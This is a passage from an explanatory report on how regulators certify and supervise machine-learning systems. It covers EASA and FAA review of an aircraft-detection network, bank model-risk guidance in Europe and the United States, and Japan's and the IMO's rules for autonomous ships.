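The developer then has to put an upper limit on the generalisation error, which is how often the frozen model will be wrong on new inputs from its domain. The simplest way is to count misses in a test. If the detector misses a share *p* of all encounters with other aircraft, the chance that it gets through *n* independent test encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it misses none, the developer can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*. The developer would need 3,000 encounters without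 a miss to support a claim of less than one miss in 1,000, and 300,000 to support a claim of less than one in 100,000.

Companies cannot easily collect that many encounters. Iris Automation, which built a similar camera system, flew more than 17,000 to train it, according to Evans. Even if the company had saved them all for testing and the system had detected every aircraft, the results would have supported a claim of no more than about one miss in 5,700 encounters.

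The calculation also assumes that the test encounters are independent and resemble those in service. A hundred frames of the same glider, for example, are closer to one independent encounter than to a hundred. The developer can instead derive a limit from the complexity of the network, but for large networks these limits are usually too loose to be useful.

PilotEye does not have to detect an aircraft in every frame. If the network missed an aircraft in 20% of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss five frames in a row only about once in 3,000 times. In practice, misses tend to cluster, because an aircraft that is hard to see against a dark hillside in one frame will still be hard to see in the next. EASA and Daedalean therefore also studied how to combine the network with conventional software that tracks an object from frame to frame.

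Robustness tests examine what happens when the input changes slightly or contains something unexpected. The developer might blur the pictures, change the brightness or add insects to the lens. Daedalean runs hundreds of scenarios on a laboratory bench, using simulated video and altered real footage. In one scenario, another aircraft approaches at a similar altitude at 150 knots.

Some objects will be missing from the training data. Suppose the network reports a traffic cone beside a taxiway as a helicopter. The false alarm would be a nuisance, and it would suggest that the network responds to some feature that cones and helicopters share. A reviewer would want to know which feature, and whether the network would miss a helicopter that lacked it. EASA asks developers to be able to investigate such errors, for example with heatmaps that mark the pixels that most influenced an answer. Cima and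 colleagues also consider monitors that check during flight whether the pictures resemble the training data.

Real flights provide some evidence that these networks can cope with new scenes. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that, in a separate project, Daedalean's landing system recognised runways that were not in its training data as well as ones that were. But runways are large and have standard markings, so this result gives little evidence of how well a network would detect a glider a few pixels wide.

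Finally, the developer moves the network from the powerful computers used for training to the small one on the aircraft. Engineers often have to simplify the network to fit, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. This changes each weight only slightly, but a faint object that scored just above the alert threshold may now score just below it. The developer therefore has to measure performance again on the aircraft's hardware and check that the answers arrive in time. If the developer later changes that hardware, it must work out which checks to repeat.

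The method is sensible, but Daedalean helped write the standard that its own product would have to meet. EASA had few alternatives, since hardly anyone else had built such a system for aircraft. The second study's report also states that it creates no expectation of future certification, so EASA did not commit to accepting PilotEye even if Daedalean followed the steps.

### The state of the rules

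EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people:

- At level 0, the system collects or analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.
- At level 1, it helps a person to take in information or make a decision.
- At level 2, it makes some decisions or takes some actions itself, under human oversight.
- At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

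PilotEye is at level 1. These levels are separate from design assurance levels, which depend on the consequences of failure, so a system that only advises the pilot could still be at a high assurance level if wrong advice could cause a crash.

EASA will at first accept learned components only below assurance levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It also requires developers to train these components on labelled examples before installation. These rules could allow PilotEye, but for now they exclude the emergency landing system on Daedalean's roadmap.

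None of this is yet binding law written for learned systems. In November 2025, EASA proposed a general framework, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal, due in 2026, would write that framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work includes the June draft of its guidance, which extends to level 3, but not the second proposal. Until the rules are final, EASA can set special conditions for each application.

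Industry was supposed to supply the technical detail in a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard would cover learned components as DO-178C covers written software, and both agencies could then accept the same evidence. When Bezzecchi and colleagues described it, the standard was still a draft, with a first version due in mid-2026. That version would cover only levels C and D because the working group had not agreed on requirements for A and B. EASA was worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rules. Neither agency appears to have adopted it yet.

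The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with simple functions whose failure would do little harm, and using existing procedures wherever they still work. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI from AI that keeps learning in use. Daedalean fixes PilotEye's network before installing it, so PilotEye is in the first group, which is easier to assess.

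Updates are a problem even for frozen models. At a panel that Evans reported on, an engineer from Joby, which is developing air taxis, said that manufacturers would like to update trained models periodically without full recertification. He said that regulators and industry still had to define a way to do it. The FDA's change control plans already give medical device makers a way to do this.

### Caution or inability to decide

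Regulators have good reason to take time over PilotEye. The detector will be least reliable in the conditions that are hardest to test, and a pilot may not notice what it misses. The first certificate would also set a precedent. Daedalean has said it is using the project to gather data for products at higher assurance levels, so a weak standard of evidence could later spread to systems that control the aircraft.

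Yet caution alone does not explain a five-year wait. PilotEye only advises the pilot, and Daedalean expected about a hundred installations a year, according to Avionics News. Such limited use is close to what the FAA's roadmap recommends for a first approval. Waiting also carries a risk, because pilots who might have been warned of a glider or drone still rely on their eyes. If the agencies thought the evidence was too weak, they could refuse the application or publish what was missing.

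In the early years, at least, the regulators probably could not have decided whether to approve PilotEye. When Avidyne applied, EASA had only just published its first guidance and the FAA had no roadmap. Gouverneur told AOPA that "no practical test of the new concepts had begun" before the project. EASA had to commission research on how to approve machine learning, including ways to measure generalisation and robustness. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which the US transport department's library published in June, still refers in its abstract to uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently. But the research behind that report ended in 2024, so it may understate what the FAA knows now.

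Before the trial of the eye test, the FDA and IDx had discussed targets, so both sides knew what result would count as success. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no thresholds for the properties that the FAA wants applicants to demonstrate. A trial could also answer the medical question more easily, because the disease was common among the participants. Near-collisions are rare, so a company has to stage or simulate most of the ones it tests.

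The agencies do have some ability to assess machine learning, though. The FAA has a chief scientific adviser for machine learning and reached an agreement with Collins. It delegates some certification work to companies, and in July 2026 it allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates for new aeroplanes (FAA, 2026). For PilotEye, however, both agencies sent their own people to Zurich. They completed two audits, which would have been hard without staff who could follow the work.

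The companies may also have caused some of the delay. While one of the earlier targets was still in place, Avidyne's founder told Aerospace Testing International that the companies expected to finalise the system only by the middle of that year. An agency cannot finish auditing a product that its makers are still changing. Since the takeover, Daedalean's owner has had strong reasons to put its engineers on military work, which does not require a civil certificate. The agencies have not said whether the next step is theirs or Daedalean's.

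Neither the FAA nor EASA has yet passed the first test of competence by showing that it can take a learned safety system through to a decision. Both have shown that they can examine how a company builds one. In the third audit they would have to judge whether the tests are good enough, and the outcome would be much better evidence of their ability than another guidance document.

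## Banking: credit models in Europe and the 2026 US guidance

Banks were using learned models long before anyone asked a regulator to approve an eye test or a traffic detector. A credit score is a simple learning system, because its weights come from the records of past borrowers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. Banks need no approval for most of their models. They validate the models themselves, and their supervisors' examiners review the validation.

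### How a bank checks its own models

Suppose a bank wants to use a machine-learning model to decide who gets a personal loan. Its current scorecard assigns points for a dozen facts about the applicant, such as income and missed payments, so anyone can see why an applicant failed. The new model adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees, and nobody can read it that way.

Banks check such models through a procedure they call model risk management. The developers train the model on old loans and test it on more recent ones, and then the bank has it validated, ideally by people who did not build it. The Federal Reserve describes three parts of this work. Validators examine the design, including the assumptions and the choice of data. They compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later did. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether it still performs well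 as customers and markets change. Validators have little theory for judging whether a model made of several hundred decision trees is soundly designed, so they may instead measure which inputs matter most or compare the model with a simpler one.

The amount of work depends on what is at stake. A bank should thoroughly validate a model that decides on billions of dollars of loans, but may do little more than keep track of one it considers immaterial. Banks generally keep an inventory of their models, which examiners can use to choose files. The Federal Reserve also wants banks to consider their models together, since several may rely on the same data and go wrong at the same time.

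An examiner reading the file for the personal-loan model would probably find good test results, but they could be misleading because the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. If the old scorecard rejected nearly all self-employed applicants, the few it accepted were unusually safe, and the new model may rate self-employed people in general as safe. Testing it on more recent loans would not expose the mistake, because the same scorecard chose those borrowers too. A good validator would look for this problem, but if the validator missed it, the examiner would have to think of it independently.

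### Models that set a bank's capital

The main exception in Europe is the internal models that large banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The legal minimum rises with the risk of the bank's loans. A bank can measure that risk with standard percentages set by law or, with its supervisor's permission, its own models.

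One such model estimates the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will default within a year. Typically the model first sorts borrowers into grades, and the bank then assigns each grade a PD based on past default rates. Machine learning could improve the sorting. The PDs go into a formula that regulators have fixed. For ordinary residential mortgages, the minimum capital per euro lent is:

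K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85) − PD]

LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.15 is the assumed correlation between borrowers, included because a recession hurts many of them at once. The part with Φ gives the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The formula then subtracts the average default rate, because banks are supposed to cover average losses in other ways, such as setting money aside in advance.

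Take a bank with €1 billion of mortgages that loses 20% of each loan that defaults:

| Estimated PD | Default rate in the very bad year | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.7% | €12.5 million |
| 1% | 11.0% | €20.1 million |
| 2% | 17.6% | €31.3 million |

If a new model lowers the estimated PD from 1% to 0.5%, the bank needs about €7.6 million less capital for the same mortgages. It saves that amount whether or not the new estimate is right, which is a strong reason not to let the bank approve its own model. The EU is also limiting the possible savings by phasing in a floor that will stop a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the measure of risk used to set capital requirements, from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method.

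A supervisor may not be able to tell from a few years of defaults whether a PD estimate is wrong, because defaults rise and fall with the economy. If the €1 billion consists of 5,000 equal mortgages, a PD of 0.5% means 25 defaults in an average year, and a PD of 1% means 50. But a recession could produce 50 defaults even if 0.5% is the correct long-run average, and several good years could make a bad model look right. EU rules therefore base PDs on long-run average default rates. This is harder to do with a machine-learning model that uses new kinds of data, such as detailed payment records, if the bank has only collected them since the last recession.

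### What the European Central Bank asks of machine learning

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Under EU law, it must let a bank use internal models of credit and market risk if the bank meets the legal requirements. The ECB's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, explains how the ECB interprets those requirements (ECB, 2025). According to the guide's opening, both banks and the ECB's supervisory teams use it.

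When the ECB revised its guide to internal models, it added a section on machine learning because banks had asked for clarification. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the section aims to ensure that these models are adequately explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity. It also sets standards for data, according to *Revised Guide to Internal Models (EGIM)*, a note by the consultancy Management Solutions.

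The requirement to justify complexity is the easiest to apply. The bank can fit an ordinary regression to the same borrowers and compare how well it and the machine-learning model separate those who later defaulted from those who did not. If a model with several hundred trees does only slightly better than a regression with a dozen coefficients, the supervisor has good grounds to prefer the regression. The supervisor can make this judgment without understanding how the trees work.

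Explainability is harder to judge. Software can estimate how much each input contributed to a borrower's grade, and a specialist can ask whether the pattern makes economic sense. If the model treats people who recently changed banks as risky, for example, the bank should be able to suggest why. But a plausible explanation of past defaults doesn't show that the pattern will continue in a recession, so the supervisor still needs data from bad years or, if the bank has no such data, a margin for error.

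Under EU law, a bank needs permission to make material changes to an approved model, but only has to notify its supervisor of smaller ones. A bank that wanted to retrain its model every month would therefore have to work out whether each new version was a material change. The FDA's change control plans let a device maker settle many of these questions in advance.

It is unclear how many machine-learning models the ECB has approved or refused. Supervisory decisions about individual models are generally confidential, and banks' public reports describe their models only in broad terms. The banks' request for clarification suggests that some wanted to use machine learning in this way, but it doesn't show whether any had succeeded.

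The ECB has a record of finding faults in conventional models. In 2021 it reported the results of about 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which had raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. At the basic 8% requirement, that corresponds to about €22 billion of extra capital. The banks had already validated these models, and many had been in use for years, so the ECB could not have found problems on this scale by simply accepting the banks' conclusions.

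### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk management that covered bank models of all kinds. It is known as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

SR 11-7 told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have them validated independently and review each one at least once a year. It also held the people who review models to a standard called effective challenge. The guidance was never law, but many banks treated it as law because examiners used it to judge them. In 2021 the agencies wrote into their regulations that examiners would not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow guidance.

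On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based. The OCC (2026) linked the change to its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden" on banks.

The new guidance keeps most of the earlier expectations but is less prescriptive about how or when a bank meets them. For example, how often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. This is sensible in principle, because a bank gains little from revalidating a stable, unimportant model every year, while a model it retrains monthly may need revalidating much sooner.

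The OCC also withdrew the 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and the model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. Experienced examiners will remember what these documents contained, but a new examiner reviewing the personal-loan model has less written guidance than one would have had in March.

### What the 2026 guidance covers

The guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The guidance covers machine-learning models that estimate defaults or detect fraud, provided they are neither generative nor agentic.

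The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may also need to follow the principles if it relies heavily on complex models. The agencies leave other smaller banks to their ordinary risk management.

A bank's size is a reasonable guide to how much it could damage the financial system, but a poor guide to the quality of its models. Hundreds of small banks could buy the same credit model from one vendor. Each might reasonably conclude that its own use was limited, even though a single mistake in the model would affect borrowers at all of them. The agencies' powers over technology suppliers are separate from their powers over banks.

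State regulators have partly filled this gap. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small.

### What banks still have to do

The agencies promise not to criticise banks for departing from the guidance, but they add in a footnote that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or follow "unsafe or unsound practices". This is the general standard under which supervisors can make banks correct dangerous behaviour.

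The personal-loan model is still subject to other requirements. US law entitles rejected applicants to the main reasons for the decision, and a bank that cannot get reliable reasons from its model may violate that law even if it has followed the guidance. A bank that ignored clear signs that its model was underestimating defaults could also be engaging in an unsafe practice.

General duties are easiest to enforce after something has visibly gone wrong. An examiner who found an inadequate validation could once cite a specific passage in SR 11-7. Now the examiner may have to argue that the weakness threatens the bank or breaks a law, perhaps before any loans have defaulted. The 2021 regulations had already moved in this direction, so the 2026 guidance is probably a smaller legal change than it appears.

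Other recent policies, though, have made it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. The OCC describes its own changes as a way to concentrate on problems that matter. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the OCC may still take enforcement action against a large bank for practices that would not prompt the same action against a community bank.

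### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance, explaining only that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to decide on suitable controls through its existing risk management.

Novelty alone is a weak reason, because banks need the most help with the systems they understand least. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that the agencies have left bankers to sort out for themselves many of the concerns about AI, especially AI agents.

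A better argument for the exclusion is that the usual validation methods do not fit these systems well. A default model might estimate that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and a year later the bank can count how many did. When a language model answers a customer's question about a mortgage, there is no estimate to compare with an outcome, so someone has to decide what would count as a wrong answer and then check enough answers. If an agent can move money, the bank also has to control which accounts it can reach. The 2026 guidance contains little that would help with that.

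This argument supports writing separate guidance, which the agencies seemed to intend. In April they said they would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such requests gather evidence and opinions from the public before an agency decides what to do. The agencies had already issued one on AI in 2021, according to an FDIC notice.

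The new request does not appear to have come out. The OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026) lists none up to 6 August, and there has been no sign of one since.

### What followed instead

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that these questions had become part of routine examinations. By October they had become more specific, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Its unnamed sources said regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

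In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest (OCC, 2026). Its sixteen components include permitted use, human control, testing and recovery from failures. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

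The framework's most useful idea is to rank systems by what they can do rather than how sophisticated they are. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Under the April definition, the rule-based agent would probably not count as a model.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the controls an examiner might consider. Before deployment, a bank may document which data and systems an agent can use, what actions it can take and when someone should suspend it. A person may approve each action in advance, which the OCC calls "human-in-the-loop", or monitor the agent with the practical ability to intervene, which it calls "human-on-the-loop". The second arrangement is cheaper but useful only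 if the person can notice a bad payment and stop it in time.

None of this is compulsory. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Banks will surely read it anyway to learn what their examiners may ask. But an examiner who gets a poor answer will still need a law or a general duty to support any formal criticism. The framework is also the OCC's alone, so it does not commit the Federal Reserve or the FDIC to the same approach.

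### Experience with models and experience with banks' reviews

Banking supervisors arguably have more experience with models than supervisors in any other field. They have reviewed credit models for decades, and they return to the same banks year after year. Defaults also give them plenty of outcomes to study, which the FAA does not have for near-collisions. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely.

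Much of that experience, however, is in reviewing banks' checks of their own models. Those checks can fail, as they did at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Less than a year after the agencies issued SR 11-7, the bank introduced a new model to estimate how much one of its trading portfolios could lose in a day. The model roughly halved the estimate. The bank's reviewers had approved it even though it relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula contained an error that understated the risk. The portfolio went on to lose about $6 billion. The model did not cause the losses, but it made the trades look safer than they were. A Senate investigation later criticised the OCC for failing to question the model.

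An examiner could have questioned that model without knowing any machine learning, just by asking why the estimate had fallen so far while the traders were still taking large risks. To question the personal-loan model, an examiner would also need to know how the training data could make its predictions wrong. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, asked the government to close gaps in AI knowledge among the agencies' staff. The group is not neutral, since it wanted examiners to have fewer "ungrounded concerns", but examiners who know too little could just as easily miss a real problem.

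Supervisors sometimes go beyond the bank's own review. The ECB's investigations led to large corrections, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. People who build credit models are well placed to criticise them. However, these checks mostly cover large banks and their capital, and an agency can extend them to other models only as far as it has enough examiners with the right skills.

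Examiners could test the personal-loan model without much of this apparatus. They could write records for a few thousand invented applicants, have the bank run them through the model, and check whether it rates the self-employed as implausibly low-risk. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already works with firms that are testing AI in live use. The US agencies would not need physical tests such as staged near-collisions or eye photographs, but they would need access to a working copy of the model and someone who could design the applicants.

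## Shipping: autonomous vessels and the 2026 international code

In December 2025 the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto became the first ship that Japan certified as autonomous. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships. The code is meant to guide other states that have to make similar certification decisions.

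### Who approves a ship

IMO's member states agree on the rules, and each ship's flag state, the country that registers it, must enforce them. The flag state can carry out inspections itself, but many leave much of the work to a classification society. Shipowners usually need a society's approval anyway, because insurers expect it for the hull and machinery.

IMO audits one part of the societies' work by comparing their construction rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers with its own goals. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary of the May meeting by the Norwegian society DNV, reports that the rules of all twelve members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), including DNV, still conform. The audit covers ship construction, so it doesn't show whether a society can assess a neural network.

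### What the ferry's system does

The Olympia Dream Seto, a ferry about 66 metres long, carries up to 500 passengers between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima, through waters crowded with ships, islands and reefs. The Nippon Foundation funds the project behind it. The foundation's *World's 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025) rates the system as equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, at which a vehicle needs no human intervention within a set area and under set conditions.

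Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) described a more modest division of work while the ferry was still in trials. The table below draws on MLIT's comparison of the project's four trial ships, *実証運航船４隻の比較*.

| Task | Who does it on the ferry |
|---|---|
| Detecting ships by radar and by AIS, the signals with which ships broadcast their position | System |
| Watching by eye, the job that cameras do on other trial ships | Crew |
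| Identifying other ships' lights, signal shapes and distress signals | Crew |
| Listening to the radio and to sound signals | Crew |
| Planning a route that avoids collisions and grounding | System, with planning software from three makers |
| Following the planned route | System, under crew supervision |

Watching by eye matters because many small boats don't broadcast AIS signals and some show up poorly on radar. The Chugoku Transport & Tourism Bureau, the ministry's regional office, confirmed in its announcement of the certificate, *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), that for now the crew are always aboard, handle the radio, and watch for lights and shapes. The operator planned to use the autonomous functions fully only once the crew knew them better, according to Science Japan. The ferry does not sail as "Level 4" suggests, though the label may describe what the system can do in good conditions.

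The public records do not show which parts of the system, if any, use machine learning. Radar and AIS tracking do not need it, and programmers can write a route planner by hand. The task most likely to use a neural network is recognising objects in camera images, which people do on this ferry. One of the planners may contain learned parts, for example to predict what other ships will do. But inspectors may have had to judge little or no machine learning to issue Japan's first certificate for an autonomous ship.

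### How Japan inspected it

The ministry set its safety standard and inspection method in June 2025, after a year of work by an advisory committee. One of its inspection officials, 緑川 (Midorikawa), in *自動運航船の検査方法の概要*, a talk from June 2026, describes four steps:

1. The owner submits the operating concept, the operational domain and a risk assessment, and simulations test the main functions.
2. Before installation, the makers' devices undergo tests separately and together.
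3. Inspectors check the installation on board. The ship then receives a certificate as an "initial-stage" autonomous ship, on which people take part in every task the system performs.
4. Inspectors examine the system at sea. If it passes, the ship receives its full certificate.

The ferry passed the first stage in July 2025 and received its full certificate on 5 December. According to the shipping company NYK (2026), the full certificate allows the crew to use the system without its developers on board.

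The most important simulations test the planner, the software that decides how to avoid other ships. The applicant has to run it through four kinds of scenario. The basic ones involve one or two other ships in open water. Others add complicated channels, reproduce the geography of the actual route, or recreate the conditions of past accidents.

There is no formula for good seamanship, so experienced navigators judge the results. In the talk *衝突・座礁回避機能（プランナー）の評価手法*, 國分 (Kokubun), a researcher at the Japan Ship Technology Research Association, explains that the navigators watched animations of each simulated encounter and used the view in a bridge simulator when an animation was not enough. They judged whether the planner avoided each ship safely under the collision regulations and whether it endangered other ships nearby.

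Navigators can spot a dangerous manoeuvre whether or not the software that chose it uses machine learning. But the simulation presumably gives the planner the other ships' positions, so a good result does not show that the sensors would have detected them. Kokubun expects computers to take over the judging eventually, using the navigators' past verdicts. If developers train a model on those verdicts, the ministry will have to assess that model too.

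The state's Okayama transport office inspected the ferry, and officials must check the tests of the system's awareness of its surroundings. For collision avoidance, however, the inspector receives the applicant's simulation results and the experts' verdicts. The announcements of the certificate do not give the number of simulated encounters or test voyages, or the pass mark.

Japan's rules are stronger on oversight after approval. MLIT's *自動運航船の安全基準・検査方法* (Safety Standards and Inspection Methods for Autonomous Ships, 2025) requires the captain or owner to promptly report certain faults even if they cause no accident. These include the system behaving differently from its specification, failing within its operational domain without prompting the crew to take over, and failing to detect that it has left that domain. The regulator can therefore learn about such faults much sooner than if it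 waited for collisions.

The same standard lets the system and the crew meet the requirements together if the owner states which tasks each performs. If the software is bad at recognising lights, the owner can assign that task to the crew. This is sensible for safety, but a certificate for an "autonomous" ship may therefore be little evidence of how well its software recognises what is around it.

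Another ship in the project, the Hokuren Maru No. 2, is probably a better test of whether Japan can assess learned perception. This 174-metre cargo ship has cameras facing in every direction, and its route includes thick fog and many fishing boats. The society ClassNK certified it on 27 January 2026 (The Nippon Foundation, *Japan's 1st RORO Autonomous Vessel Certification*, 2026), and it passed the ministry's inspection on 9 February. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) gives an average "operational rate" of 96% in the ship's first tests. That is presumably the share of time the system was running, so it does not measure how many boats the system missed.

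### The code of May 2026

IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) at a meeting that ended on 22 May. It applies to cargo ships, so it would not cover the Olympia Dream Seto, although Japan used an earlier draft to write its own standard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage. IMO invites states to apply the code to smaller ships where practicable.

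The code is goal-based, meaning it states what a ship must achieve and lets the owner choose how. To avoid collisions, the navigation system must be able to comply with the international collision regulations. Its decisions to change course or speed must be timely, and avoiding one danger must not create another intolerable risk. The owner can meet these requirements with radar, cameras, hand-written software or a neural network.

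States may use the code voluntarily from 1 July 2026. An experience-building phase will collect data from ships that use it, and IMO's safety committee was due to consider the framework for that phase in December. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), work on a mandatory version should begin in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

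DNV reports that the committee recognised these dates might have to change. DNV also notes that states can adopt the mandatory version before the experience-building phase is complete. A voluntary period makes sense while so few of these ships exist, but it will help IMO write better rules only if owners report failures as well as successful voyages.

### What the code requires of people

Every ship under the code must have a human master, who is responsible for it at all times and can intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but must be on board if anyone else is. The navigation system may draw up a voyage plan, but the master has to approve it before the system uses it.

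The crew or remote operators must be able to understand what the system is doing, check its decisions and override it. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. People must also have "ample time" and enough information to take over.

A code can require human oversight and still define autonomy as operation without human intervention, since a system can steer by itself under specified conditions while a person remains able to stop it. The adopted definition of "autonomous" includes the words "under specified conditions". In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis of a late draft, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between the oversight requirement and the definition of autonomy.

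The harder problem is giving a remote operator enough time to act. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers half a nautical mile in 90 seconds. If its cameras first detect a fishing boat at that distance, the operator has to notice the alert, understand the situation and act before the ship gets there, and a large ship also needs time to turn. How much time the operator has depends on how early the system detects the boat, and if the system never detects it, there may be no alert.

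### What the code leaves open about learned components

None of the code's 24 chapters mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning, even though IMO's announcement describes the code as supporting "AI-enabled" ships. The code does contain principles for software in general. Software must have a defined operational domain, and developers must test it throughout its life. All its decision-making processes must be explainable, and its data sources must be auditable. The principle on bias is a single sentence telling developers to prevent it.

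These are reasonable aims, but an inspector would struggle to apply them to a neural network. The code sets no limit on how often a detector may miss a boat and provides no method for checking whether the training data cover the route or whether an explanation is good enough. Under the code, each autonomous system should also detect whether it is still within its operational domain. For a camera network, that means detecting when the images differ too much from its training data. As with the drone detectors in snow, the network's own output may not reveal the problem.

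Under the code, the submitter, usually the owner or builder, proposes a plan for verifying each ship's autonomous functions, including how they respond to unexpected inputs and equipment faults. The flag state must approve the plan and agree on the criteria for success. Simulation may support a full-scale test but not replace it. The flag state can also issue a provisional certificate for trials in a limited area. A capable flag state could use these powers to ask for everything the FAA wants to know about a learned aircraft detector, but a less capable one could approve a weak plan without violating the code.

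The European Commission pointed out this gap before IMO adopted the code. The draft proposal in its *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) argues that the code would not give states sufficient procedures for assessing AI in navigation and communication equipment. Without an objective standard, certifiers would have to refuse applications or approve them on inconsistent criteria. The proposal asked IMO to develop standards for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The Commission has its own interest in such standards because it must take the EU's AI Act into account when it sets rules for marine equipment. Its point also applies to ordinary ships, which can carry radar that uses AI to classify objects.

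Software updates are another weak spot. The code calls for an extra survey after major changes, which may include updates that could affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. Retraining a neural network that processes camera images might affect none of these and still make it worse at detecting small boats. *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), from the classification societies' association IACS, asked IMO to have each ship's official record show the certified software version and the point at which a new version needs checking. The adopted form has no field for this information. A flag state could add it under survey requirements. Otherwise, a surveyor who boards a ship may have no easy way to tell whether it still carries the approved model.

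### How classification societies fill the gap

Classification societies have begun to write the missing methods themselves. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from the French society Bureau Veritas, includes example risk assessments for data, for developing and operating a model, and for the people who use it. DNV has published a recommended practice for assuring systems that contain AI. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* (Kasimatis), DNV describes how its wider frameworks for autonomous ships turn the code's general goals into an "assurance case" for each project.

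An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Suppose an owner wants to use a camera network to detect fishing boats. The main claim might be that the ship will detect them early enough to avoid them whenever visibility is above two nautical miles. To support it, the owner would have to show that:

- the training and test pictures include the kinds of boat, light and weather found on the route;
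- on voyages kept out of the training, the network detected a stated share of boats at a stated distance;
- a separate instrument warns the crew when visibility drops below the limit;
- officers in a simulator took over in time when the network failed.

The society's engineers then look for the weakest step. If all the test voyages took place in summer, they could ask for winter ones or limit the certificate to summer. This is much more useful to a surveyor than an instruction that software must be robust. The owner, the society and the flag state still have to agree on what share of boats is enough, and another society might accept a lower share.

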